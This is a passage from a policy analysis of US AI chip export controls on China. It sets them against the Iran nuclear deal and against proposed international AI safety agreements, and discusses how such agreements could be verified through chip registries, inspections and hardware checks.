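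Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the measures have a good chance of passing. But as of 4 December neither house had voted on the final text, and negotiators removed the GAIN AI Act at a similar stage a year earlier. The administration is also not united behind tighter limits. In late November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said older Nvidia chips needed no further restrictions, according to ABC News' *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026).

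In July, Beijing condemned the three measures as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026). If the president signs them in late December, they will take effect shortly before the trade truce expires on 10 January.

Any bill that has not become law by 3 January 2027 expires with the current Congress and must be reintroduced. The next Congress will probably be at least as willing to pass it, because Democrats will control both houses and many of them want tighter limits than the Republicans have proposed. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced a bill in December 2025 to ban sales of the H200 outright. Elizabeth Warren, his counterpart on the Senate Banking Committee, supports all three measures in the defence bill. Republican support is strong too. House Speaker Mike Johnson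 saw a "developing consensus" for limiting China's access after the scandal at Nvidia, according to Reuters' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026).

President Trump could still veto a separate bill. The House vote on remote access well exceeded the two-thirds needed to override a veto, but votes on individual H200 licences would probably be closer. In January 2026 the Foreign Affairs Committee split along party lines over a statement that selling the H200 to China endangers national security. The new majority could pass resolutions against such licences and force the president to veto them, but it would need many Republican votes to stop a sale.

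### The agreement with Iran

American sanctions on Iran show how hard it can be to offer relief from penalties that Congress has written into law. In July 2015 Iran reached an agreement with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China. Iran promised to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67%, far below the roughly 90% used in weapons, and to keep no more than 300 kilograms of it, both for fifteen years. It also accepted much closer inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear agency. American officials estimated that Iran would then need about a year to make enough material for a bomb, up from two or three months.

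Iran carried out its main physical commitments before it got most of the sanctions relief. It took about two-thirds of its uranium-enriching centrifuges out of service and sent most of its enriched uranium to Russia. In January 2016 the IAEA confirmed that Iran had met these commitments, and the UN, the European Union and the United States eased their sanctions.

The laws imposing the main American sanctions let the president waive them for periods such as 120 or 180 days. President Obama issued waivers instead of asking Congress to repeal the laws, so every few months he or his successor had to renew the waivers or let the sanctions return. Under the agreement, the United States would not seek repeal until 2023.

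Obama had little choice but to proceed without a treaty, which would have needed 67 votes in the Senate. In September 2015, 58 senators voted to move forward with a resolution against the agreement, two short of the number needed to end debate. In March that year, 47 Republican senators had warned Iran's leaders in an open letter that the next president could revoke the agreement "with the stroke of a pen". Tom Cotton, who organised the letter, is now a sponsor of the Senate's AI OVERWATCH Act. That bill extends the review period to 60 days for notices sent between 10 July and 7 September, the same dates as in Congress's 2015 law for reviewing the Iran agreement.

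President Trump withdrew from the agreement on 8 May 2018, although the IAEA was reporting that Iran had kept to the limits. By November the United States had restored its sanctions in full. These also exposed foreign companies that traded with Iran to penalties, so European governments could stay in the agreement but could not provide much of the promised business.

Iran did not abandon its commitments at once:

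| Commitment | When Iran stopped keeping it | Time after US withdrawal |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on the amount and enrichment of uranium | July 2019 | 14 months |
| No enrichment at the underground Fordow site | November 2019 | 18 months |
| Limit on the number of centrifuges | January 2020 | 20 months |
| Extra inspections under the agreement | February 2021 | 33 months |

The inspections outlasted the main limits by more than a year and a half. Even after February 2021, the IAEA kept its basic right under an older treaty to inspect declared nuclear material. Some cameras also stayed in place until June 2022. Iran had reasons to move slowly. It hoped that Europe would make up for some of the lost trade and that a new American president would return to the agreement. Partly complying with the agreement also kept UN sanctions away.

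President Biden tried to return to the agreement. In talks during 2021 and 2022, Iran asked for a guarantee that no later president would withdraw again, and American negotiators replied that they could not bind Biden's successors. The talks also stalled over an IAEA investigation into undeclared sites and the American designation of Iran's Revolutionary Guards as a terrorist organization. By then Iran was enriching uranium to 60%.

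The UN sanctions had the opposite design from the American relief. If a member of the agreement complained of serious violations, the sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. Russia and China therefore could not use their vetoes to protect Iran. Britain, France and Germany used this "snapback" on 28 August 2025, about seven weeks before the provision expired, and the sanctions returned a month later. The three countries had offered to delay this step if Iran restored inspections, accounted for its enriched uranium and resumed talks with Washington.

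The threat was credible, but Iran still did not concede enough to prevent the sanctions. In June, Israel and then the United States had bombed Iran's nuclear sites while American and Iranian negotiators were still holding talks, so Iran had little reason to think that cooperating would keep it safe. Relations have since worsened. In July 2026, Senate Democrats voted against opening debate on the defence bill, partly because they opposed a war with Iran. In September, the president signed another sanctions law (The White House, *Congressional Bill H.R. 5334 Signed into Law*, 2026), and any new offer of relief would have to take it into account.

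### What uncertain relief can buy

Iran's record shows that a country may accept real limits in return for sanctions relief that could end. Iran kept to the main limits for more than three years, including the 14 months after the United States withdrew from the agreement. But uncertain relief is much better at securing commitments that the country can reverse than ones it can't.

Suppose an agreement offers ten years of relief. The first year is certain, and after that there is a probability q each year that the relief ends for good. The expected number of years of relief is

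(1 − (1 − q)¹⁰) / q

This gives about 6.5 years if q is 10% and 3.8 years if q is 25%. If a country has to make a permanent sacrifice at the start, equal in value to six years of relief, it should agree in the first case and refuse in the second. But if it makes its sacrifice year by year, and can stop when the relief stops, it may gain from the agreement at either level of risk.

Iran's choices fit this reasoning fairly well. It stored centrifuges instead of destroying them, and it kept its scientists and most of its sites. It made some changes that were hard to reverse, such as filling the core of an unfinished reactor with concrete, but it could rebuild most of what it gave up.

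A government that paused a training run under an AI agreement could reverse that decision fairly easily. Giving a rival a list of all its data centres would be much harder to reverse, because the rival would still know where they are. A government that doubts the American promise might therefore agree to the pause but refuse to provide the list, and inspectors would then have trouble checking the pause.

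Sanctions relief that might be reversed can also be worth less than it appears, even while it lasts. Large European banks mostly avoided Iran even after relief began in January 2016, partly because they feared violating the remaining American sanctions and partly because the lifted ones might return. Airbus agreed to sell Iran's national airline about 100 aircraft but had delivered only three when Trump withdrew from the agreement. The French oil company Total also gave up a major gas project. Iran did sell far more oil while the waivers lasted, because buyers could benefit from one cargo without counting on another.

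Chips are a safer thing to be promised than access to banks, because a buyer keeps the chips that have already arrived, while bank access can be withdrawn. An uncertain promise of chips might therefore win more concessions than an equally uncertain promise of sanctions relief won from Iran. The seller takes the greater risk, since a country could receive its chips and then stop complying. With rented computing power, the customer takes the greater risk because the seller can cut off access, so the customer has less reason to make a lasting commitment in return.

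### How a firmer threat can weaken a promise

A law against selling chips to China would make the American threat to withhold them more believable. Beijing could no longer expect to get the ban lifted by restricting mineral exports for a few months, and Nvidia could not get it lifted by persuading the president. But the same law would stop the president from supplying those chips in return for a safety commitment, so China would have less reason to agree to limit its AI development.

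The Blackwell ban would have this effect for 18 months. An American negotiator could tell Beijing in 2027 that better conduct might bring better chips, but only Congress could allow their sale. The law might still help the negotiator, since Schelling's argument about tied hands suggests that Beijing would stop pressing for small concessions the president had no power to make. That helps only if Beijing also believes that Congress would change the law for a good enough agreement.

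For the H200, the AI OVERWATCH Act would make a promise of chips less certain without making the threat to withhold them much stronger. Congress could object to a licence the president had promised, but it could not make BIS issue one the president had decided to refuse. The Senate's April text would also require BIS to certify that a sale did not harm the American lead in computing power. A large supply of chips given in return for safety inspections might fail that test. None of the requirements in the April text concern whether the buyer tests its models for dangerous abilities or has accepted limits on training, so a safety commitment would not help an application.

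Khawam also objects to the ban on the most advanced chips, because a ban reflects the threats of a particular moment but can remain law long after they have changed. He would prefer Congress to review those sales too, without a fixed prohibition. Congress has left an outdated trade restriction in place before. In 1975, it denied normal trade to communist countries that restricted emigration. Russians could leave freely by the early 1990s, but Congress did not lift the restriction on Russia until 2012.

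Others think Washington should not offer advanced chips at all. Khawam quotes Chris McGuire's view that no policy of selling them to China can be workable and enforceable while also protecting national security. If McGuire is right, Washington loses nothing by being unable to promise chips, but it would have to offer China something else for its cooperation, such as lower tariffs or limits on U.S. AI development.

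### Relief written into law

Congress could reduce the conflict by putting the penalty and the relief in one law. The law might forbid sales of advanced chips unless inspectors confirmed that China was meeting specified safety commitments. Once inspectors confirmed this, BIS would have to license an agreed amount of computing power each year, and it could stop only after a finding that China had broken its commitments. Both governments would then know the conditions for starting and stopping sales.

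Congress did something similar in 2000, when it agreed to end its yearly votes on normal tariffs for Chinese goods once China joined the World Trade Organization. The president first had to certify that China was joining on terms at least as good as those it had negotiated with Washington. This promise was firmer than the yearly renewals because breaking it would have required another law.

Even with the 2000 law still in place, President Trump raised tariffs on Chinese goods in 2018 under other laws. A law promising chips would have the same weakness if BIS could still put the buyer on the Entity List, send Nvidia a letter or impose a prohibitive fee. Congress would need to restrict those powers for chips covered by the agreement, while allowing an exception for a real emergency, though a broader exception would make the promise less credible.

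American law on nuclear exports is a closer model. The United States may supply reactors and fuel only under an agreement that meets conditions set by Congress. The conditions normally include international inspections and an American right to take back material if the partner tests a nuclear device. Such an agreement can take effect unless Congress passes a resolution against it. China signed one in 1985, but Congress then demanded assurances about Chinese nuclear exports. After the Tiananmen Square killings, Congress suspended cooperation. President Clinton did not give the final certifications until January 1998, more than twelve years after the signing. That is far too slow for chips, which could be several generations out of date by then.

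A smaller change would suit the current bills better. Congress could keep the Blackwell ban but promise to vote within, say, 60 days, without amendments, on any verified safety agreement that included chips. China could require the vote before it did anything irreversible, and the president could not lift the ban without one. Congress might still reject the agreement, but China would find out before making its largest concessions.

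Congress could also protect orders already placed. In 1985, after President Reagan blocked equipment for a Soviet gas pipeline, it restricted the president's power to use new foreign-policy controls to interrupt existing contracts. If Washington licensed chips in small batches, a similar rule would let a buyer count on the current batch, even if unsure about the next.

All these designs require Congress to decide what it wants from the controls. *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, an American research organisation, says that US policy has not settled on a goal or a way to measure success. If the goal is to keep China as far behind as possible, no Chinese safety commitment would justify supplying the best chips. The AI OVERWATCH Act leans towards that goal, since it requires the government to write an "American Artificial Intelligence Victory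 Strategy". But the Senate's April text also requires officials to assess whether China would make fewer chips of its own if it could buy American ones. That assessment would help Congress judge how much it might obtain from China in return for a lasting promise of chips.

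## Safety agreements that depend on controlling chips

Most proposals for international agreements on advanced AI require governments to find out where AI chips are and how they are used. Fewer require one government to control another's supply. Frequent changes to US export rules are a serious problem for an agreement that rewards its members with American chips, but they matter less for one in which the United States and China inspect each other's data centres.

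### Three designs

The strictest of the three designs is a draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It is meant to stop anyone from building AI much smarter than people at every mental task until researchers know how to make it safe. The United States and China would form an Executive Council that decides by consensus. Other countries could join, and a technical body would keep the records and coordinate inspections.

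The draft limits training by the total number of arithmetic operations. Nobody could train a new model with more than 10²⁴ operations, about a third of what DeepSeek used for its V3 model. American and Chinese inspectors at the data centre would both have to give written approval for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Smaller runs would need no permission.

Members would also have to declare any cluster with more computing power or memory than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. Sixteen H100s would take about a week to reach the lower limit and two years to reach the upper one. Each country would have 120 days to register its clusters and put them in monitored buildings. It would then have to update the register every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips.

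If the Council suspected a hidden site, inspectors could demand entry within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year in each country. Penalties would start with extra monitoring, the surrender of hardware and sanctions. As a last resort, members could sabotage or bomb a data centre. A country that wanted to leave would have to give a year's notice and hand over or disable its large clusters.

The Council must approve each inspection of a suspected site by consensus, so the United States or China could veto an inspection on its own territory. The other government would then have to rely on its intelligence agencies or move to harsher measures.

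Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement works more like a club, in which countries get advanced chips by accepting safety rules. It could begin with the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, because they dominate the supply chain. A new International AI Agency would check whether importing countries properly regulate their largest training runs. Belfield notes that governments have tended to apply extra scrutiny to runs above 10²⁶ operations, a hundred times the upper limit in the draft treaty. He does not say how many chips a country could import without certification.

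The members would introduce the agreement in four phases. First, they would give every advanced chip an identity number and record its owners in a registry, which could start with reports from only six companies. Second, they would hold each owner responsible for missing chips and audit a random sample. Third, they would require security features in the chips. They would not withhold chips from countries that had not accepted the agency's rules until the last phase. A country that lost access could regain it by complying again.

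Belfield thinks the agency would probably start without China, because of general hostility, Chinese objections to the export controls and allied fears of espionage. China's access to chips would then depend on the judgement of an agency it had no part in running.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) examines how rival governments could check each other's compliance with AI rules, but leaves the choice of rules to them. For example, a rule could require developers to test, before widely releasing a powerful model, whether it would help people make weapons of mass destruction. The verification scheme covers work that uses thousands of AI chips for several months, and any group of governments could adopt it.

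Baker and colleagues propose six layers of checks: security features inside chips, devices that intercept the data passing between chips, sensors that measure things such as power use, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Each layer, if fully developed, could verify compliance on its own, so the scheme could still work if one failed. The agreement would have to set the penalties. A refusal to cooperate could count as a violation, as it does in nuclear non-proliferation, and Baker and colleagues suggest that several parties should have to approve any enforcement action.

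### What depends on export controls

The three designs need very different things from the countries that supply chips.

| Design | Needs control of the chip supply | Needs only the members' consent |
|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | Keeping chips and chipmaking tools from countries that do not join | Training limits, the register, inspections and factory monitoring |
| Belfield | The reward for joining and the penalty for breaking the rules | Audits, data-centre inspections and safety rules at home |
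| Baker and colleagues | Nothing essential, though fewer smuggled chips would make checking easier | All six layers, except that intelligence agencies can work without consent |

The draft treaty would require the United States to relax its chip export controls on China. Members would normally allow sales of AI chips to one another and refuse sales to outsiders. Sales of chipmaking equipment would need the Council's unanimous approval, so the United States could still veto them. If enacted, the ban on Blackwell sales that Congress was considering in December 2026 would conflict with the treaty, and Congress would have to repeal it or let it expire.

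Taiwan would also complicate an agreement, because it makes most of the world's AI chips but many governments do not recognise it as a state. Scher and colleagues suggest copying Taiwan's nuclear arrangements. Taiwan does not belong to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it accepts inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency under an agreement with the agency and the United States.

Belfield's agreement depends most on American policy. In 2024 he expected the chip controls to continue for the foreseeable future because both US parties strongly supported them. The controls have continued, but the US government has since offered China the H20 and H200 chips for reasons unrelated to AI safety. A country that might have accepted inspections in return for chips can now hope to get the chips through a trade deal instead.

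The domestic rules that Belfield wanted to build on were no more stable. A 2023 US executive order required developers to report very large training runs, but another order revoked it in January 2025, as Ansari notes.

Belfield's reliance on export controls is not typical. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight detailed proposals, including the draft treaty and Baker and colleagues' scheme but not Belfield's agreement. Seven include a registry of chip locations, and seven include on-site inspectors at data centres. Only three include export controls on AI chips, two include controls on chipmaking equipment, and three include inspections of chip factories.

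Aaron Scher helped write three of the eight proposals, so they are not eight independent opinions. The count for factories is probably too low, because Koopmanschap and Barten list the draft treaty's monitoring of chip production under production tracking. A proposal that does not mention export controls may take the existing American ones for granted.

Export controls can help even when an agreement does not formally require them. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, point out that controls keep chips in fewer countries, so fewer governments have to take part. They add that strong controls and very good security for model weights might make an international agreement unnecessary for a while, because the United States could regulate the most advanced AI by itself. That looks much less likely now that Chinese models are so close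 behind American ones.

### How to check

*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) argues that governments' ability to agree on limits may depend on whether they can verify compliance. A chip registry is the easiest part of verification to set up, but inspectors need other ways to check that it is accurate.

Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, rate ten checks that the United States could introduce within about a year. They chose them to enforce export controls but think they could also help monitor an international agreement. These are their ratings for six of them:

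| Check | What it involves | Maturity | Effectiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export documents | Tracing a sample of chips from manufacturer to user | Relatively established | Low |
| On-site inspections | Counting chips and reading serial numbers | Established | High |
| Remote video inspections | Viewing the data centre by camera | Relatively established | Medium |
| Random return requests | Making the user send back chosen chips at short notice | New | High |
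| Response-time checks | Timing how fast a chip answers a trusted server | New | High |
| Cloud audits | Checking how much computing power customers receive | New | Medium |

Even on-site inspections can fail. In 2026 American prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to the indictment, the scheme used dummy servers with copied labels and serial numbers in place of the real ones, which had already left. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during an inspection. Avellar and Grunewald therefore recommend that inspectors test whether the equipment works and check the identity of the people showing them round.

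The response-time check works because signals cannot travel faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres per millisecond. If a chip answers a server within 10 milliseconds, it must be within 1,500 kilometres, since the signal has to travel there and back. A slow answer proves much less, because the network may be busy. The check also does not work while a chip is in a warehouse. Scher and Thiergart warn that anyone who extracts the secret key a chip uses to identify itself can make another device answer in its place.

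Inspectors can know where a chip is without knowing what it is doing. One way to find out is to account for all of a data centre's available chip time. A centre with 1,000 H100s has 720,000 chip-hours in a 30-day month. Suppose the operator declares how it used them, and inspectors confirm 700,000 hours by rerunning samples of the declared work on computers both sides trust. On Scher and colleagues' assumptions about speed, the other 20,000 hours would allow about 7 × 10²² operations. That is far below the draft treaty's upper limit but seven times its lower one, so the inspectors could rule out a banned training run but not a smaller, unapproved one.

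Inspectors could also slow the connections between groups of chips. That would make large training runs impractical but still let the chips run a finished model, which only needs to receive and send text. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 128 chips with fast connections to one another but a very slow link to everything else. They think data centres could do this with small changes to existing equipment if inspectors have physical access.

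Software can already recognise training from signs such as power use and network traffic. Ansari reports 95% accuracy across ten kinds of model under cooperative conditions, but nobody has systematically tested the method on an operator trying to disguise a training run.

More reliable remote checks would need new hardware. In one design that Ansari describes, a chip would contain 10,000 small security blocks, each with fewer than 40,000 transistors. The blocks would count down an allowance of computing and stop the chip from working when the allowance ran out. Together they would use about 0.5% of the transistors on an H100. Nobody has built a working prototype. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop such features, and another four years for enough of the new chips to enter use. If work began at the end of 2026, the chips would be ready for a treaty sometime between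 mid-2032 and the end of 2034.

Chinese officials are unlikely to accept these features if American companies design them alone. They have already accused Nvidia of hiding a tracker and an off switch in the H20, and Belfield's third phase would openly include both. A location check could also show a rival which buildings to attack in a war, and the draft treaty allows military strikes as a last resort.

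Baker and colleagues recognise that governments may not trust the companies that make the chips. They propose separate monitoring devices that both sides have examined, some of which could work with chips already in use. For features built into the chips, they propose publishing the designs and scanning finished chips to check that they match. American inspectors would have the same difficulty trusting Huawei's chips, so neither side could expect the other to take its word.

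Parties can also share control over a switch. Belfield describes chips that would start a large training run only after every party had approved it electronically. Scher and colleagues mention a stronger version, in which the United States and China could each permanently disable the other's large clusters. That would discourage both countries from leaving the agreement, but it would also let each cripple the other's AI industry in a crisis.

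The lack of such hardware delays remote checks more than it delays an agreement. Scher and Thiergart argue that inspectors with enough physical access can often do the same job. Governments therefore face a political trade-off between letting foreign inspectors into their data centres and waiting for technology that can replace them.

### Counting chips outside any register

An agreement would have to begin by counting chips that no international register has ever listed. The draft treaty converts them into H100 equivalents using total processing performance (TPP):

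H100 equivalents = number of chips × TPP of each ÷ 15,824

By this measure, 16 H100s equal about 107 of Nvidia's H20s. But the draft also counts memory, and 14 H20s have more memory than 16 H100s, so a buyer would have to declare a cluster of as few as 14 H20s. The memory test closes a gap like the one that let Nvidia design the H20 for China.

Smuggled chips are the most obvious problem. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that between 100,000 and 1 million H100s had reached China. A later SemiAnalysis estimate, based on the smuggled chips' power use, converts to about 1.1 million. Even 100,000 would be enough for 6,250 clusters of 16 chips.

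Stockpiled parts and domestic production add to the uncertainty. Outside estimates of how many Ascend 910C processors Huawei could make from its foreign logic dies range from 1 million to 1.45 million, with each processor equivalent to 0.76 H100s. Huawei's newer 950s should add about 535,000 H100 equivalents in 2026, though the example below assumes that this estimate could be 25% too high or too low.

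| Source | Low estimate | High estimate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smuggled Nvidia chips | 100,000 | 1,100,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Huawei chips with stockpiled dies | 760,000 | 1,100,000 | 340,000 |
| Ascend 950s made in 2026 | 400,000 | 670,000 | 270,000 |
| Total | 1,260,000 | 2,870,000 | 1,610,000 |

The table counts chips in H100 equivalents and leaves out those that Nvidia sold to China legally, because Nvidia's records at least show the first buyer. If China declared the low total, outside analysts could not prove it wrong even if another 1.6 million H100 equivalents existed, which is about 100,000 times the draft treaty's threshold for a single cluster.

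A country could break the rules by hiding far fewer chips than that. One per cent of the gap is about 16,000 H100 equivalents. On Scher and colleagues' assumptions, these could perform 10²⁴ operations in about 17 hours and 10²⁶ in about ten weeks, if they worked together as well as H100s. A limit of 10²⁶ operations would give inspectors much longer to find the site, but it would also allow far more powerful models.

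Detection also depends on the size of the site. Koopmanschap and Barten cite evidence that satellites can reliably find data centres that use more than 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. Satellites would probably find 16,000 chips at one site but might miss them if they were split equally among four. Training a model across several sites is harder than training it at one, but the technique is improving.

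Scher and colleagues expect governments to find clusters of more than 10,000 H100 equivalents on the first day, clusters of about 100 by day 100, and clusters of 16 only in the second year. But their draft agreement gives countries 120 days to register every cluster larger than 16, so many countries could miss the deadline without intending to cheat.

Cooperation would reduce some of these errors more easily than others. TSMC presumably knows how many dies it made for the companies that supplied Huawei, so its records could settle much of the disagreement about the stockpile. Inspectors in Chinese factories could count new chips as they left. Smuggled chips would be the hardest to find, because smugglers falsify documents and even the Chinese government may not know where they all are.

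American export controls created the market for smuggled chips, and a steady ban would have created one too. Frequent changes to the controls probably make the chips harder to trace. Each change can prompt owners to sell, as some did after the November 2026 rule, and each resale is another chance to lose track of the chips.

China would have similar doubts about an American declaration. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch AI could not trace about 4.5 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to a particular company. It attributed 1.12 million of these to China and 3.36 million to owners elsewhere, including some small companies it knew about. China would want to know how many of the 3.36 million were in secret American data centres.

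The problem of hidden chips should shrink with time if inspectors can track every new chip. They would then have to search for hidden chips only once, at the start, and any they missed would gradually wear out or become obsolete. But tracking every new chip requires access to Chinese factories as well as TSMC's, and access to the Chinese factories matters more every year as China's production grows.

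### Do agreements need stable controls?

Washington's export controls are too unstable for it to credibly promise China a steady supply of chips. This is a strong objection to Belfield's agreement to limit Chinese AI, but it does not make such a deal impossible. A country might accept inspections in return for benefits that could end, as Iran did, particularly if the chips arrived in regular batches and the country could send the inspectors home when deliveries stopped.

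The objection is weaker against the draft treaty, where the main American concession is to stop developing more powerful AI. In return for accepting the same limit, China would get the right to send inspectors into American data centres. A change in the chip rules would not remove that right. It might persuade Beijing that Washington generally breaks its word, but inspections exist largely because the two sides do not trust each other.

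The Cold War offers some support for this. The Soviet Union long objected to foreign inspectors, so the first arms control agreements of the 1970s relied on satellites and other methods that each side could use alone. But the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles allowed inspections of former missile production sites for thirteen years, and a 1991 treaty on long-range weapons led to hundreds of inspections in its first few years. The United States and the Soviet Union did not buy missiles from each other, so neither could enforce the treaties by cutting off supplies.

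Chips are harder to monitor than missiles because they are small and companies use millions of them for ordinary business. Inspections last only as long as both governments want them. The United States withdrew from the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty in 2019, accusing Russia of violating it. Still, the treaty lasted 32 years, far longer than the controls on AI chips have existed.

China's own chip industry could make an agreement easier in some ways. A country that can make its own chips would lose less if Washington stopped chip exports after inspectors had been let in. It also has more to offer, such as access to its factories or a limit on their output. An agreement in which each side opens its factories to the other might be easier to defend in Beijing than one in which China qualifies for American exports.

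For now, Huawei produces far too little computing power compared with Nvidia for a simple exchange. China would stay far behind if the Council limited each country to its current output, and Nvidia would have to stop making almost all its chips if the Council limited both countries to Huawei's level. A compromise should become easier as Chinese production grows, but by then there will be more factories to inspect and China will have less reason to fear losing American chips.

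Supplier leverage matters when a country refuses an inspection. A government that had been supplying chips could stop, which would hurt the other side gradually and leave time to negotiate. If Washington had already blocked the chips for another reason, it could not use that penalty and would have to choose between broader sanctions, which would also hurt American companies, and sabotage or military action. Unstable export controls could therefore make the draft treaty more dangerous to enforce, even though they do not prevent the two governments from signing it.

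The draft treaty faces a similar problem with countries outside the agreement, because it relies on access to chips to persuade them to join. A government in Southeast Asia that saw Washington drop one set of limits and impose another within two years might doubt that membership would secure its supply. China could also supply some of these countries, so a joint American and Chinese promise might be more convincing than an American one. But both would have to keep it, and each would be tempted to make exceptions for friendly countries.

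Export rules may also affect who pays for better checks. Chip companies have little reason to spend years on monitoring features that only a future treaty would need. They would have more reason if governments required those features for exports, as the Chip Security Act partly would, and kept the requirement long enough for a new generation of chips to reach the market. Baker and colleagues point out that reliable checks could let Washington replace some countrywide bans with limits on how buyers use their chips. American companies could then sell more, which would give them a commercial reason to support inspections.
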